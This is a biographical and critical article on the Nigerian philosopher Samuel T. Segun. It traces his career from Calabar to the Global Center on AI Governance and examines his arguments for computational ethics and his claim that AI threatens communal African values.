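# Samuel T. Segun: his career and his work on AI ethics and governance

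## Education, research posts and the path to AI ethics

Samuel Temitope Segun is a Nigerian philosopher who works on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence. He studied at the University of Calabar in Nigeria and the University of Johannesburg in South Africa, and is a senior researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG), a South African research organisation. His main writings on AI are a 2020 article in favour of "computational ethics", the practical work of putting ethical principles into a form a machine can compute; a 2024 article on the danger AI poses to certain African values; and a 2025 paper on AI safety in Africa, which he led and wrote with 24 co-authors.

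AI ethics is the study of what is right and wrong in building, using and treating AI systems. AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and institutions people use to steer AI. AI safety is work to find and prevent harm from AI systems, which Segun and his co-authors take to include social, economic and environmental harm as well as technical failure. Segun trained as a philosopher and took up governance and safety later, through advisory work for United Nations bodies and his job at the GCG.

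### Calabar and the word "African"

Segun holds a bachelor's and a master's degree from Calabar, according to the Global Center on AI Governance, whose profile of him gives neither subjects nor dates. The master's was very probably in philosophy, and he had it by the end of 2014, when he signed a journal article as "MA, Department of Philosophy". He also has an MBA from the University of the People, again with no date given. He held two early fellowships that had no obvious connection with computers: a West African youth integrity fellowship from the UN Development Programme and the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International in 2013, and a fellowship from the Young African Leadership Initiative in 2016.

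His longest collaboration began at Calabar, with Jonathan Chimakonam, the philosopher who founded the department's journal, *Filosofia Theoretica*. The editorial board in the first issue of 2014 lists Chimakonam as editor-in-chief and "Segun Samuel" as apparently in charge of graphics. The second issue that year included an article by Segun.

In *The Prefix “African” and Its Implication for Philosophy in Africa*, Segun asked what people commit themselves to when they put the word "African" in front of "philosophy". He distinguished "denialists", who hold that Africa has no philosophy distinct from the Western kind, from "affirmatives", who hold that it does. Segun sided with the affirmatives, but he argued that African philosophy may differ from Western philosophy only in its approach and not in kind, because the problems of logic, ethics, metaphysics and knowledge are the same everywhere.

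Most of the article deals with mistakes made by people on his own side. The main one is what he called, following the philosopher Paulin Hountondji, the myth of unanimity, the belief that Africans share one way of thinking. Segun blamed anthropologists and Placide Tempels, whose *Bantu Philosophy*, as he read it, extended findings about Bantu-speaking peoples to the rest of the continent. He also blamed African writers who begin sentences with "we Africans". He cited communal clashes as evidence against the myth, arguing that peoples who thought alike would have had no cause for them. That argument is weak, since neighbours who agree about nearly everything still fight over land and office. His better argument was that colonial borders enclosed hundreds of groups with no common language, religion or past. He also had a practical worry that if beliefs are attributed to whole peoples, individual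 thinkers are overlooked and nobody looks for an African Socrates or Kant.

Segun also harshly criticised ethnophilosophy, the practice of presenting a people's myths, proverbs and customs as its philosophy, but he didn't want to discard the material. He proposed a "systematic ethnophilosophy" in which a single thinker takes a principle from a culture, treats it as a hypothesis, criticises it, and turns a description of what some people believe into a claim about what anyone ought to think or do. His examples were *ibuanyidanda*, from which Innocent Asouzu developed a philosophy of complementarity, and *njikoka*, which Godfrey Ozumba made into a principle of integration. Segun gave both the same standing as utilitarianism, but he would have left a study of "the Akan concept of morality" to sociologists and ethnographers.

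He also objected to treating "African" as a race or colour. The Romans first used the word for Africa's northern coast, and a racial reading excludes North African philosophers from African philosophy.

Segun didn't entirely follow his own rules. He repeated with approval a contrast from Ozumba and Chimakonam between Western thought, which they call exclusive, and African thought, which they call complementary and inclusive. This generalises about a whole continent, even if, as he would have said, it concerns approach and leaves content open. His test for what counts as African philosophy also changes. In one place it is work by Africans who reflect on their own circumstances, and in another a European does African philosophy simply by reading Asouzu. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, still relied on the 2014 article's central warning,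 citing the article to make clear that by "African ethics" he did not mean one outlook common to all people of African descent.

### Johannesburg: consciousness and machines

In 2018 Segun received the University of Johannesburg's Global Excellence Stature Fellowship for doctoral research. The GCG does not say when he finished the doctorate, but he appears to have done so between September 2019, when a conference programme listed him as "Mr", and 2021, when Stellenbosch University took him on as a postdoctoral fellow. The GCG describes the degree as a PhD in "Computational and AI Ethics". He was a candidate in the philosophy department, so the phrase probably describes his field rather than a degree programme. His public profiles do not give the thesis title or the supervisor's name.

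According to a biographical note his publisher printed in 2019, Segun wanted to build an ethical theory for "autonomous intelligent systems", machines that act without a person directing each step. He wanted to base it on African values so that it could compete with Western theories. In *Making Afro-ethics Computational*, a fifteen-minute talk in Johannesburg that September, Segun (2019) outlined how one might put such an ethic into computable form.

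Springer published the book with the biographical note, *New Conversations on the Problems of Identity, Consciousness and Mind*, in early 2019. Its chapters put forward separate theories of personal identity, consciousness and the relation between mind and body. The GCG's profile calls Segun "the author", but the book has four: Chimakonam, Uti Ojah Egbai, Segun and Aribiah Attoe. Egbai was a senior lecturer at Calabar. Attoe had taken his first two degrees there and, like Segun, was a doctoral candidate in philosophy at Johannesburg.

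Segun wrote the chapter on consciousness. It addresses what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem, the question of why brain activity comes with any experience at all, such as the felt quality of pain or of the colour red. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia. An older view, epiphenomenalism, treats them as by-products of the brain that have no effects of their own. Segun named his alternative "equiphenomenalism". It holds that qualia are a necessary product of consciousness and must occur at the same time as the neural activity, or there is no consciousness. Under the theory, a person's report of an experience counts as reliable data if and only if it correlates with an objective account of brain activity.

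The rule is sensible for a laboratory because it gives subjective reports a place in the science of consciousness without treating them as infallible. But it is doubtful that the rule closes the gap Chalmers pointed to, since even an exact correlation between a brain state and a feeling doesn't explain why they occur together. Enyimba (2021) reviewed the book in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*.

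Segun seems to have worked on minds and machines at the same time, though this is an inference from his publications and a biographical note, not his own account of how he came to AI ethics. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists his article on African philosophy in 2014, the book on the mind in 2019, and two articles on AI ethics in 2021, one of which, the article on computational ethics, had appeared online the year before. The order of these publications suggests a move from African philosophy to the mind and then to machines, but the biographical note, from 2019, shows more overlap. Segun was already well into a doctorate on the ethics of machines when the consciousness chapter came out, and he gave his interests as the philosophy of AI, neurophilosophy, business ethics and African intellectual development.

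The subjects are connected because asking whether a machine could be a moral agent soon leads to asking whether it could be conscious. Segun's later work on machine ethics treats artificial consciousness as one of the field's open questions. The doctoral project also looks a lot like the programme he described in 2014, when he said that an African philosopher should take a principle from the culture, criticise it and make it prescriptive. The project does this by developing a theory of machine conduct that starts from African values and has to compete with Kantian and utilitarian ethics.

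### Stellenbosch, Pretoria and the United Nations

At Stellenbosch, Segun joined the School for Data Science and Computational Thinking, where he worked on a project called "Data and Computational Ethics in Africa". He has a longer-standing connection with the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR) at the University of Pretoria. He was an affiliate of its philosophy group by 2019, and the GCG still lists him as a research fellow of CAIR's AI Ethics Group. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who heads Pretoria's philosophy department, leads that group. She and Segun edited *Selected Issues in the Ethics of AI* (2022), the book version of a 2021 journal issue for which Segun had been lead guest editor. During his doctorate he also belonged to an initiative of the engineers' association IEEE on ethics in the design of autonomous systems.

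Segun continued to work on the philosophy of mind. In 2023 Springer published *Conversations on African Philosophy of Mind, Consciousness and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection on the relation of mind and body, consciousness, the ethics of AI and the meaning of life. It combines the mind, African philosophy and AI, which Segun had mostly treated in separate publications. Philosophie.ch's bibliography page, *Samuel Temitope Segun*, lists the five editors in the order Attoe, Segun, Victor Nweke, John Umezurike and Chimakonam. The "conversations" of the title refer to the method that Chimakonam developed and that Segun had used in 2019, in which a philosopher works out a position by engaging critically with rival ones. Segun is also a fellow of the Conversational School of Philosophy, the society that Chimakonam convenes.

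Segun has also worked for several United Nations bodies. He was a consultant on AI innovation and technology at the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics of the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). According to the GCG, he led the development there of a toolkit on responsible AI innovation in law enforcement, part of an INTERPOL-led project. For the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), he reviewed guidelines that help states write a national strategy on AI in security and defence. He has also consulted for the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism on AI and the prevention of violent extremism. The GCG gives no dates for this work, but its profile of him, which includes publications from 2025, describes the counter-terrorism work as current.

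This is governance work. Segun's doctorate dealt with how autonomous machines should make ethical decisions, while the police toolkit covers what officers and their superiors should do before and after they trust a machine. The 2024 article on African values brings both subjects together, with police use of facial recognition as one of Segun's cases.

### The Global Center on AI Governance

Rachel Adams and Fola Adeleke set up the GCG in early 2024 to reduce the global inequalities that AI makes worse, as they explain in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Adams is its chief executive. She has degrees in literature, human rights law and philosophy and wrote *The New Empire of AI* (2024), according to her World Economic Forum biography, *Rachel Adams*. The GCG had a team of 13 in its second year. One of its two main projects is the Global Index on Responsible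 AI, whose first edition compared how far governments in 138 countries protect people's rights in the use of AI.

The other is the African Observatory on Responsible AI, where Segun is a research fellow. Its staff and their network of scholars gather evidence on how people in Africa design and adopt AI, teach courses, and advise governments and the African Union. UNESCO appointed the Observatory to assess how prepared nine countries in southern and eastern Africa were to implement UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The team had finished four of the assessments when the first annual report came out. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund both the index and the Observatory.

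The GCG gives no start date for Segun, but he probably joined in 2024. The organisation did not exist before then, and he listed it as his affiliation in the article on African values, which the journal *Data & Policy* accepted in May 2024 and published later that year.

His profile also lists him as editor of *AI, Ethics and Policy Governance in Africa*, a special collection in the Cambridge University Press journal *Data & Policy* that the profile describes as a 2024 book. Its nine papers grew out of a track the Observatory ran at a London conference in July 2024. One of them is by Segun, who stepped aside as editor while the journal handled it. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Attoe and the philosopher Thaddeus Metz for their comments on the draft. Segun prefers Metz's account of African relational ethics in the article, but the acknowledgement is no evidence that Metz supervised his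 doctorate.

Segun has done most of his work at the GCG with others. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) had 25 authors, seven of them from the GCG, including Adeleke and the head of research, Leah Junck. Segun and Adams discussed the paper that September at a public webinar, which Research ICT Africa describes in *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025). Segun also co-wrote a 2025 article, with Adams as first author and eight others, on what generative AI can and can't do for social and economic problems in low- and middle-income countries.

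Segun also teaches on the University of Cape Town's certificate course in AI, ethics and policy in Africa, which the Observatory helped to launch in 2024. The twelve-week course covers AI development in the context of the continent's history and economic inequalities. Twenty people took the pilot.

The following year, the GCG launched *The Algorithmic Review*, an online publication in which researchers explain their work on technology and justice to readers outside universities. Segun edits the publication, which carried eight articles in 2025/26, including one on how African countries might deal with AI-generated disinformation during elections and another on how language models are changing text analysis in the social sciences.

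The most recent dated source for Segun's position in late 2026 is the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), in which Adams calls him "our Senior Researcher". But Benton (2025) called him "Senior Research Lead" in *ACEPS*, an emailed invitation to a talk at the University of Johannesburg. The university's centre for epistemology and the philosophy of science hosted the talk, on 7 October 2025, about how to design language models that do justice to speakers of different languages.

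## The case for computational ethics

Writers on AI have used "robot ethics", "machine ethics", "machine morality" and "friendly AI" for overlapping subjects, and some treat machine ethics as a part of robot ethics. In *From machine ethics to computational ethics*, his 2020 article in *AI & Society*, Segun tried to separate these subjects. He also argued that the practical work of building ethical machines had been overlooked among them and needed its own name.

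Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics show why that work is hard. Under the laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless that would cause such harm, and protect itself unless that conflicts with either duty. Segun lists the obstacles to programming these laws that Roger Clarke identified in the 1990s. Their words are ambiguous and depend on culture, applying the laws takes judgement, no programmer can foresee every situation, and a robot may face a dilemma in which every option breaks a law.

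### Robot ethics and machine ethics

Segun's first division resembles a common distinction between AI systems as objects, the tools people make and use, and AI systems as subjects with an ethics of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* treats the two separately. Segun calls the ethics of how people design, use and treat intelligent machines "robot ethics". It covers whether a machine's design and purpose are ethical, what rights machines might have, and how living with them affects people.

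Segun classes autonomous weapons and algorithmic bias as issues of design and purpose. He doubts that anyone can yet regulate the building of such systems, since a person with the right skills can make a robot in a garage without a licence. On rights, he reports a European Parliament committee's idea of "electronic personhood" and Joanna Bryson's objection that people who grant robots rights are giving up some of their own responsibilities. His main examples of life with machines are sex robots and care robots. A care robot doesn't suffer from stress and is always available, and some care is arguably better than none. Critics reply that handing care to a machine offends the dignity of the person who needs care, who may feel lonely and treated like an object.

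Segun treats machine ethics as the theory of how machines might make moral decisions and whether they could be moral agents. One of its four themes is how to program a machine to be ethical, which mostly means choosing an ethical theory, such as Kant's ethics of duty or utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce. Another is how the machine should reach its decisions. This includes what Segun calls the framing problem: a machine has to recognise that a situation is morally significant before it can apply any principle. The other two themes are whether a machine could be a moral agent, answerable for what it does, and whether it could be conscious.

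To say which machines he means, Segun relies on four kinds of ethical agent that the philosopher James Moor distinguished in 2006:

- **Ethical-impact agents** do good or harm without any moral reasoning. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, repeat Moor's example of the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that replaced enslaved children.
- **Implicit ethical agents** behave well because their designers built the good behaviour in. A cash machine pays out the right amount, but it has no representation of honesty.
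- **Explicit ethical agents** represent ethical principles and use them to work out what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and computes its next move.
- **Full ethical agents** can make moral judgements and justify them, as people can, and have consciousness, intentions and free will.

Segun wrote that nobody had built a full ethical agent and that developers were working towards complex explicit ones. He classed self-driving cars and care robots as explicit agents, which is too generous. If a car brakes for pedestrians only because engineers made it do so, it is an implicit agent. According to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), a system is explicitly ethical only when it considers right and wrong when deciding what to do. The paper explains that such systems are desirable because designers can't work out in advance the ethics of everything a machine might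 do in a changing environment.

### What computational ethics adds

Computational ethics also involves writing decision-making algorithms and testing them on counterfactual cases and in simulated scenarios before anyone uses the machine. Segun distinguishes it from computer ethics, which deals with the conduct of computing professionals and with matters such as privacy and property.

All three fields deal with moral agency. Robot ethicists ask whether a machine could have rights. Segun thinks the answer depends partly on whether the machine is a moral agent, and machine ethicists work out what would qualify it as one. Computational ethicists then try to build a machine that meets those conditions. Segun also says that we cannot talk about artificial moral agency if we are unable to build it. This claim is too strong, because a builder first needs an account of moral agency to tell whether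 a machine has it.

He also wants computational ethicists to simulate consciousness, which he thinks would provide evidence that artificial consciousness is possible. That is doubtful too, because a program that behaved exactly like a conscious being would still leave open why any physical process comes with experience, a question he had discussed in 2019.

### Four reasons and the meaning of "least harm"

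Segun gives four reasons for calling computational ethics "an important frontier". It is practical, and without it, he says, discussion about building ethical AI would be only theoretical. It also addresses questions that robot ethicists don't usually ask. These include tractability (whether an ethical principle can be made precise and simple enough to compute), the framing problem, and how a machine should act under moral uncertainty. Simulation can help with these questions. Segun quotes a description by Ruvinsky (2007) in which researchers give simulated agents different ethical principles, confront them with dilemmas and observe what happens to the group.

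Third, Segun argues that computational ethicists can supply a formal framework for principles that are hard to compute. They would use knowledge representation, the branch of AI that puts concepts and facts into a form a program can draw conclusions from. His example is the principle that "right acts are acts that cause the least harm", which a machine can follow only after someone defines "least harm".

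Suppose a machine has two options, and a programmer scores injuries in points. The numbers here are invented for illustration and are not Segun's.

| Option | Who is hurt | Total injury | Worst injury to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five people, 2 points each | 10 | 2 |
| B | One person, 8 points | 8 | 8 |

If least harm means the smallest total harm, the machine should take option B. If it means keeping the worst injury to any one person as mild as possible, the machine should take option A. Both definitions are precise and easy to compute, so the difficulty is the moral choice between them. The programmer also has to decide whether lost money counts as harm, and whether a one-in-ten risk of an 8-point injury is as bad as a certain injury of 0.8 points.

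Segun also mentions the trolley problem, which shows that a measure of harm may not be enough. People may be willing to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, yet refuse to push a man off a bridge to save five. Because one person dies in place of five in both cases, a program that counts deaths would treat them alike. A program that compares only the worst injury to any individual couldn't choose between acting and not acting, since someone dies either way. To reproduce the common judgement, a programmer would have to add information about how the death is caused.

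Testing can also expose a fault in a principle that seemed sound. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) imagine an algorithm that gives priority for kidney transplants to patients in better general health. Researchers who ran it on patient data might find that it disadvantaged poorer patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses. They would then revise the principle and test it again. The case is hypothetical, but it supports Segun's claim that ethicists can learn from experiments.

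The fourth reason is that computational ethics joins several disciplines. Ethics supplies the principles, logic gives them a formal structure, knowledge representation unpacks their meaning, and computing and robotics build them into a working machine. Robotics is the least convincing of these. Segun includes it because people tend to care for things that have a body, but that concerns how people treat machines, which he himself classifies as robot ethics.

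Segun mostly has in mind principles that people write out and code, but a note in the article mentions "bottom-up" methods, in which a machine learns from experience. AI laboratories now shape their models' conduct largely by training, which is closer to the bottom-up methods, though Segun does not make this comparison himself.

### Is it a separate field?

Segun himself raises the objection that computational ethics is no different from what computer scientists and robot ethicists already do. He replies that it takes a rich knowledge of ethics, which perhaps only a moral philosopher has, and some understanding of knowledge representation. This is a good answer to who should do the work, but it doesn't show that computational ethics is a new subject.

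Teams of the kind he wanted already existed. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had been publishing since 2005 on how to implement ethical theories, and they called the work machine ethics. Their *Machine Ethics* describes the field as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving dilemmas, so that the machines can act responsibly through their own decisions. Segun cites the Andersons as evidence of what computational ethicists have achieved, but the article he cites has "machine ethics" in its title, as does the Miles Brundage paper he cites on tractability.

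Segun's own lists also make the distinction between the two fields less clear. He gives programming machines to be ethical as the first theme of machine ethics, and he lists the framing problem under both fields. He tries to separate them by treating machine ethics as theoretical. Its practitioners ask which theory suits a machine, and computational ethicists find out by building the machine. This distinction is coherent, but it separates two stages of one project. Even the stages are hard to separate, because a programmer may discover only while writing the code that they have to choose between total injury and worst injury, which is a question of moral theory. Segun himself says at one point that the two fields "differ slightly", although he calls computational ethics distinct in the abstract.

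Other authors have generally divided the field differently. Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) surveys working implementations under the name of machine ethics. *Big data ethics, machine ethics or information ethics?* (Zuber, Kacianka and Gogoll, 2022) is a guide for software developers who are lost among the subfields, and it assigns both the question of moral agency and its possible technical design to machine ethics. Mabaso's doctoral thesis at the University of Pretoria, *Robots are not ethical like people* (2020), proposes that robots learn from morally admirable people and sets out to show that such a robot is technically feasible. Segun uses Mabaso's related work on rationality as an example of what computational ethicists study, but Mabaso calls the project machine ethics.

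The term "computational ethics" has caught on somewhat, but with other meanings. Awad and colleagues use it for a programme that also includes modelling how people make moral judgements, and in their glossary they define the design and implementation of ethical machines as machine ethics. Zhong and colleagues combine the two terms as "computational machine ethics" and do not cite Segun.

Segun's new name for machine ethics also doesn't remove a more basic doubt about it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether machine ethics is a consistent idea. On a weak reading, a machine can "have an ethics" without reflecting or even acting, and on a strong reading there may be no machines that qualify. A program that only minimises an injury score would satisfy Segun's practical aim, but it is debatable whether it has an ethics.

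Segun's complaint that people discussed ethical machines more than they tested them has stronger support. Nallur found no settled way to validate implementations objectively. Five years later, Zhong and colleagues reported that nearly half the papers they examined on top-down methods, which start from stated principles, had no evaluation. They also found no standard measures or benchmarks for comparing systems.

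### Making Afro-ethics computational

In his 2019 Johannesburg talk, *Making Afro-ethics Computational*, Segun had already begun to apply the method to an ethic that programmers had neglected. He set out three steps for giving a machine an ethic. The first is to choose an ethical system that suits a top-down method, a bottom-up method or a mixture of the two. Next, the ethicist puts the system into analytic form, stating its main features clearly enough to work with. The last step is to write a syntax, the formal language in which the machine will represent the ethic, and a utility function, which scores outcomes so that an algorithm can compare them. In the least-harm example, defining harm as total injury belongs to the analytic step, and the formula that adds up the points is the utility function.

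He chose Afro-ethics, his term for ethical ideas prominent among many sub-Saharan peoples, in which communal relationships are central. He called it "unstructured", unlike Kantian or utilitarian ethics, and said that this makes the problem of tractability more evident. He doesn't elaborate in the talk's abstract, but the other theories probably give a programmer a clearer starting point. Utilitarianism has a quantity to maximise, and Kant's ethics has a test of whether one could will that everyone act on the same rule. If duties depend on relationships, a programmer must first decide how to represent a relationship, including who the people are to each other and what has happened between them.

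Experience with robots partly supports Segun. A roboticist writes in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that consequentialist ethics is easier to build than an ethics of duty or virtue, because a robot can estimate the consequences of its actions by simulating them. Programmers have since modelled Kantian rules several times. An overview by Zhong and colleagues lists these attempts alongside utilitarian and virtue-based ones, but has no heading for an African ethic.

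A theory can have a clear structure, however, and still require too much computation to be practical. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, follows computer scientists in calling a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. His example of an intractable problem is choosing the best salad from a bar where ingredients that taste good separately may taste terrible together. Thirty ingredients allow more than a billion salads, and someone who judged one every second would need about 34 years to find the best.

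A machine that looks for the best combination of actions can face the same explosion. Stenseke examined problems from consequentialist, duty-based and virtue ethics and found that most of them were intractable, especially when the machine had to find the best answer rather than a good one. He concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible. Segun's use of "tractability" conflates the difficulty of stating a principle precisely with the difficulty of computing its answer in a reasonable time. Afro-ethics may well be harder to state precisely than its rivals, but computing the rivals' answers is a serious problem too.

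Segun covered only the first two steps in the talk, citing a lack of space and time. He doesn't seem to have published the third. The works PhilPeople lists for him run to 2023, and none has a title or summary that suggests it contains an Afro-ethical algorithm. In the 2024 article, Segun asks whether AI endangers African values rather than how to code them. His doctoral thesis may contain more, and the Global Center on AI Governance still lists computational ethics among his research interests.

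Metz, who had commented on a draft of Segun's article on computational ethics, argued in *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility* (2021) against programming systems such as self-driving cars to maximize utility. Metz's position needn't rule out the third step, because a utility function in the technical sense only ranks outcomes and could give weight to relationships as well as welfare. But a programmer who accepted his position couldn't adopt the utilitarian formula unchanged. Moore, at the University of Cape Town, considered Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity, alongside utilitarian and duty-based theories as a guide for machines in *Fully moral artificial agents* (2025). Moore concluded that such agents are possible, and used the old name, machine ethics, for the subject.

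## The argument that AI endangers African values

Before Segun argued that AI endangers African values, he argued that AI ethics had too few African voices. In his introduction to the June 2021 special issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*, which became his book with Ruttkamp-Bloem, he wrote that culture shapes how people think about ethics, and that most scholars who had written on AI ethics were Europeans and Americans working in Western traditions. He meant the issue's six articles to widen the field. They cover whether machines can act morally or be wronged, personhood, social robots, and explicability, the demand that people be able to understand how a system reaches its results.

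Segun's evidence for the influence of culture included the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Respondents everywhere tended to save many people over few. The preference for saving the young was weaker in countries such as Japan, China and Saudi Arabia, and Segun connected this with respect for elders in collectivist cultures. The survey shows that moral preferences vary, but it is poor evidence about Africa because the site ran in ten languages, including English but not Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba. A survey of preferences also cannot settle what a car ought to do. Segun himself had drawn this distinction between what people prefer and what ought to be done in 2014.

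He also used the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, which means giving a speaker less credit because of prejudice about, for example, race, gender or accent. Segun applied it to whole systems of knowledge, such as indigenous knowledge that outsiders dismiss until a European or North American anthropologist appropriates it. The idea fits a reviewer who rejects an argument because it comes from Africa, but it fits less well if African scholars are never included in the discussion. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, distinguishes it from hermeneutical injustice, in which structural barriers keep a group from contributing to shared knowledge, and suggests that barriers to global AI discussions are an example of the latter. Carman and Rosman, in *Should we trust machines?*, agree with Segun that remedying the exclusion requires diversity from the point when people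 decide what counts as ethical AI.

### The steps of the 2024 argument

The article on African values, which Segun published in December 2024, goes further. Its claim is that AI, as companies now develop and use it, threatens two values that nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics prize. Segun doesn't number his steps, but they come to this:

1. AI systems carry values.
2. Most of these systems come from the global North, from companies whose main aim is profit, and they carry the individualism of those societies.
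3. Sub-Saharan ethics gives a central place to communal relationships and to a kind of human dignity that depends on them.
4. AI, as companies and governments now use it, undermines both.
5. Both are worth defending.

Segun takes the first and least controversial step from Dan McQuillan's book *Resisting AI*, in which AI means both the calculations and the institutions that apply them. The University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026) supports this step with the history of colonial rulers using technology to conquer, watch and classify their subjects, which gives Africans little reason to regard technology as neutral.

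For the second step, Segun compares technology companies with colonial powers. He cites Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), which argues that Western technology monopolies share characteristics with traditional colonialism and that countries in the global South import their products with little scrutiny. Segun adds that companies take data from Africans without informed consent and pay poor wages to the people who label images for self-driving cars. These are good reasons to call the industry exploitative, but they don't show that its products carry individualism. One of the advanced models Segun lists, WuDao 2.0, comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and in 2021 he had treated China as a collectivist culture. He is also much less careful about "the West" than about Africa, and accepts a description of Western individualism that leaves out the West's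 socialist and religious communitarians.

He supports the last step by showing how central the two values are to sub-Saharan ethics. Their importance to a great many people gives outsiders a reason not to undermine them, but it doesn't establish that the values are correct. He turns next to the philosophical theories he needs to make that case.

### Community, vitality and dignity

Segun concedes that other cultures value community too. He calls the emphasis on it African in the way that American football is American, even though people play it elsewhere.

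African philosophers disagree about why community matters. Ifeanyi Menkiti and Augustine Shutte see it as the means by which a human being becomes a person. People achieve personhood in this sense by entering more and more deeply into relationships with others. On this view, an act is right if it promotes communal relations in a way that helps the agent realise herself. Segun contrasts this with Kant, who ties self-realisation to making moral decisions independently of one's desires, and with utilitarians, who would understand it as satisfying desires or avoiding pain.

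Segun prefers Metz's view that communal relationships are good in themselves. On this view, an act is right if it honours people for their natural capacity to relate harmoniously, and wrong especially if it prizes discord. One practical reason for his preference is that philosophers have already applied the theory to bioethics, law and politics. Another is that it can support individual rights. If every person has dignity because of this capacity, a community can't simply sacrifice a member to keep the peace.

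For Metz, a communal relationship combines identity with solidarity. People who identify with one another think of themselves as "we", share a way of life and cooperate on common goals. People who show solidarity sympathise with others and act for their good. Either can exist without the other. Supporters of a football club may identify with one another but never help one another, while an anonymous donor helps strangers without identifying with them.

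Segun also bases dignity on this capacity to commune with others or be communed with, whereas Kant based it on the ability to reason and govern oneself. On Segun's account, a person who can't reason still has dignity if other people can include and care for them. He adds vitality, or vital force, an idea from African thought about what makes a life go well. A vital life is strong, creative and growing, while a poor one is weak, static or repetitive. On this view, depression is bad because a depressed person isn't thriving and can't function within a community. Segun holds that human beings have more vital force than other creatures, and of a different quality, and that this is why they have inalienable rights and cats and dogs do not.

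The account is inconsistent about psychopaths. Following Menkiti, Segun says that a psychopath would not count as a person and, having no remorse or empathy, would lack the capacity to commune. But other people can still care for a psychopath, which is enough for dignity elsewhere in the article. The inconsistency comes from combining Menkiti's theory, in which someone can fail to become a person, with Metz's, in which people have dignity by nature. A theory of rights needs Metz's version, because a state is most likely to violate the rights of people who have behaved badly.

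Segun also connects dignity with the principle of least harm. In 2020 he had left others to define harm, but he now defines it as injury or anything that degrades a person's ability to commune, and he holds that degrading someone is wrong whatever the net consequences. This definition adds substance to the principle, though a programmer would still have to decide how to compare damage to a friendship with a physical injury.

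### Could a care robot belong to the community?

Metz allows that someone can be part of a communal relationship as its object, by receiving solidarity without returning it. Segun concludes from this that care robots and robot nannies, and possibly sex robots, could enter the moral community if people identify with them and show them solidarity. The machines wouldn't need to be conscious, rational or able to feel pain. Autonomous weapons and self-driving cars are unlikely to enter the moral community, because people don't relate to them in that way.

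This doesn't fit easily with the rest of the article. In the passage Segun quotes, Metz speaks of those who can "by nature" be party to such relationships, which hardly describes a manufactured robot. Segun later says that nobody can commune successfully without vital force. He could reply that a robot, like a pet, might belong to the community without having dignity, but then he would need to say what people owe it. Also, if affection gives a machine moral standing, a company can give its product standing by making it lovable, yet Segun condemns companies for engineering such attachment.

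### Negative added values and absent values

Segun coined terms for two ways AI systems go wrong. A system has "negative added values" when it brings in something that conflicts with relational ethics. It has "absent values" when its developers leave out something that matters in the places where people use it.

Hiring software is an example of negative added values. Employers use applicant tracking systems to sort thousands of CVs by keywords and other criteria. These systems may favour candidates from elite universities or famous employers, and can pass over qualified people from disadvantaged groups or with names the system treats as foreign. Segun objects that the software reduces a person to numbers and holds back the economic growth of individuals and communities, which he considers part of communal well-being.

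His other main example of negative added values is social media. He argues that recommendation systems centre on the individual user, and that young Africans who spend time on these platforms absorb individualism and isolation. His evidence is thin. He cites a Pew Research Center survey showing that younger Africans are more likely than older ones to go online, and an American health institute's statement that young adults who use social media are three times as likely to be depressed. The survey doesn't measure anyone's values, and the depression figure doesn't show whether social media use leads to depression or depression leads to social media use.

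His example of absent values is Facebook's handling of the Nigerian protests against police abuses in October 2020. Facebook had built a system to deal with disinformation after the 2016 American presidential election. When users shared photographs and videos of the police abuses, the system flagged them as false and deleted them. This silenced protesters, because nobody had adapted the system to the situation in Nigeria. A milder example is a medical system that was designed for Western hospitals and doesn't account for the needs of rural African communities.

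The Facebook case is a persuasive example of a company moving software from one country to another without enough thought, but Segun doesn't argue enough for its connection with communal ethics. A protest disrupts harmony, and a government could appeal to harmony to justify suppressing one. He could answer that the protesters were showing solidarity with victims of the police, and that a peace that rests on ill will isn't valuable under Metz's theory.

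Values are also "at risk" in two different senses in these examples. Hiring software violates a value that people still hold, while social media, if Segun is right, makes people stop holding it. Most of his evidence is of violations. To show that AI is eroding communal values in Africa, he would need studies that track over time what people there believe and how they treat one another.

### Faces, reoffending scores and advertisements

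Segun begins the article's discussion of dignity with facial recognition. The software turns a face into measurements, such as the spacing of the eyes and the width of the nose, and compares them with a database. Segun cites research from 2018 to 2020 that found error rates of over 30 per cent for darker-skinned women, and accepts that many systems have since improved. A false match can put an innocent person in jail, away from family and friends. The relational view draws attention to the damage to that person's relationships, which an error rate does not measure.

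He also objects to police taking people's facial data without consent. His example is Ed Bridges, who sued the South Wales Police. The force had used facial recognition on more than 60 occasions and may have scanned 500,000 people. Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019, but the Court of Appeal found breaches of privacy, data protection and equality law. The judges reached that result without African ethics, so although the case shows that relational ethics and European law can agree, it doesn't show that the harm is to a specifically African value.

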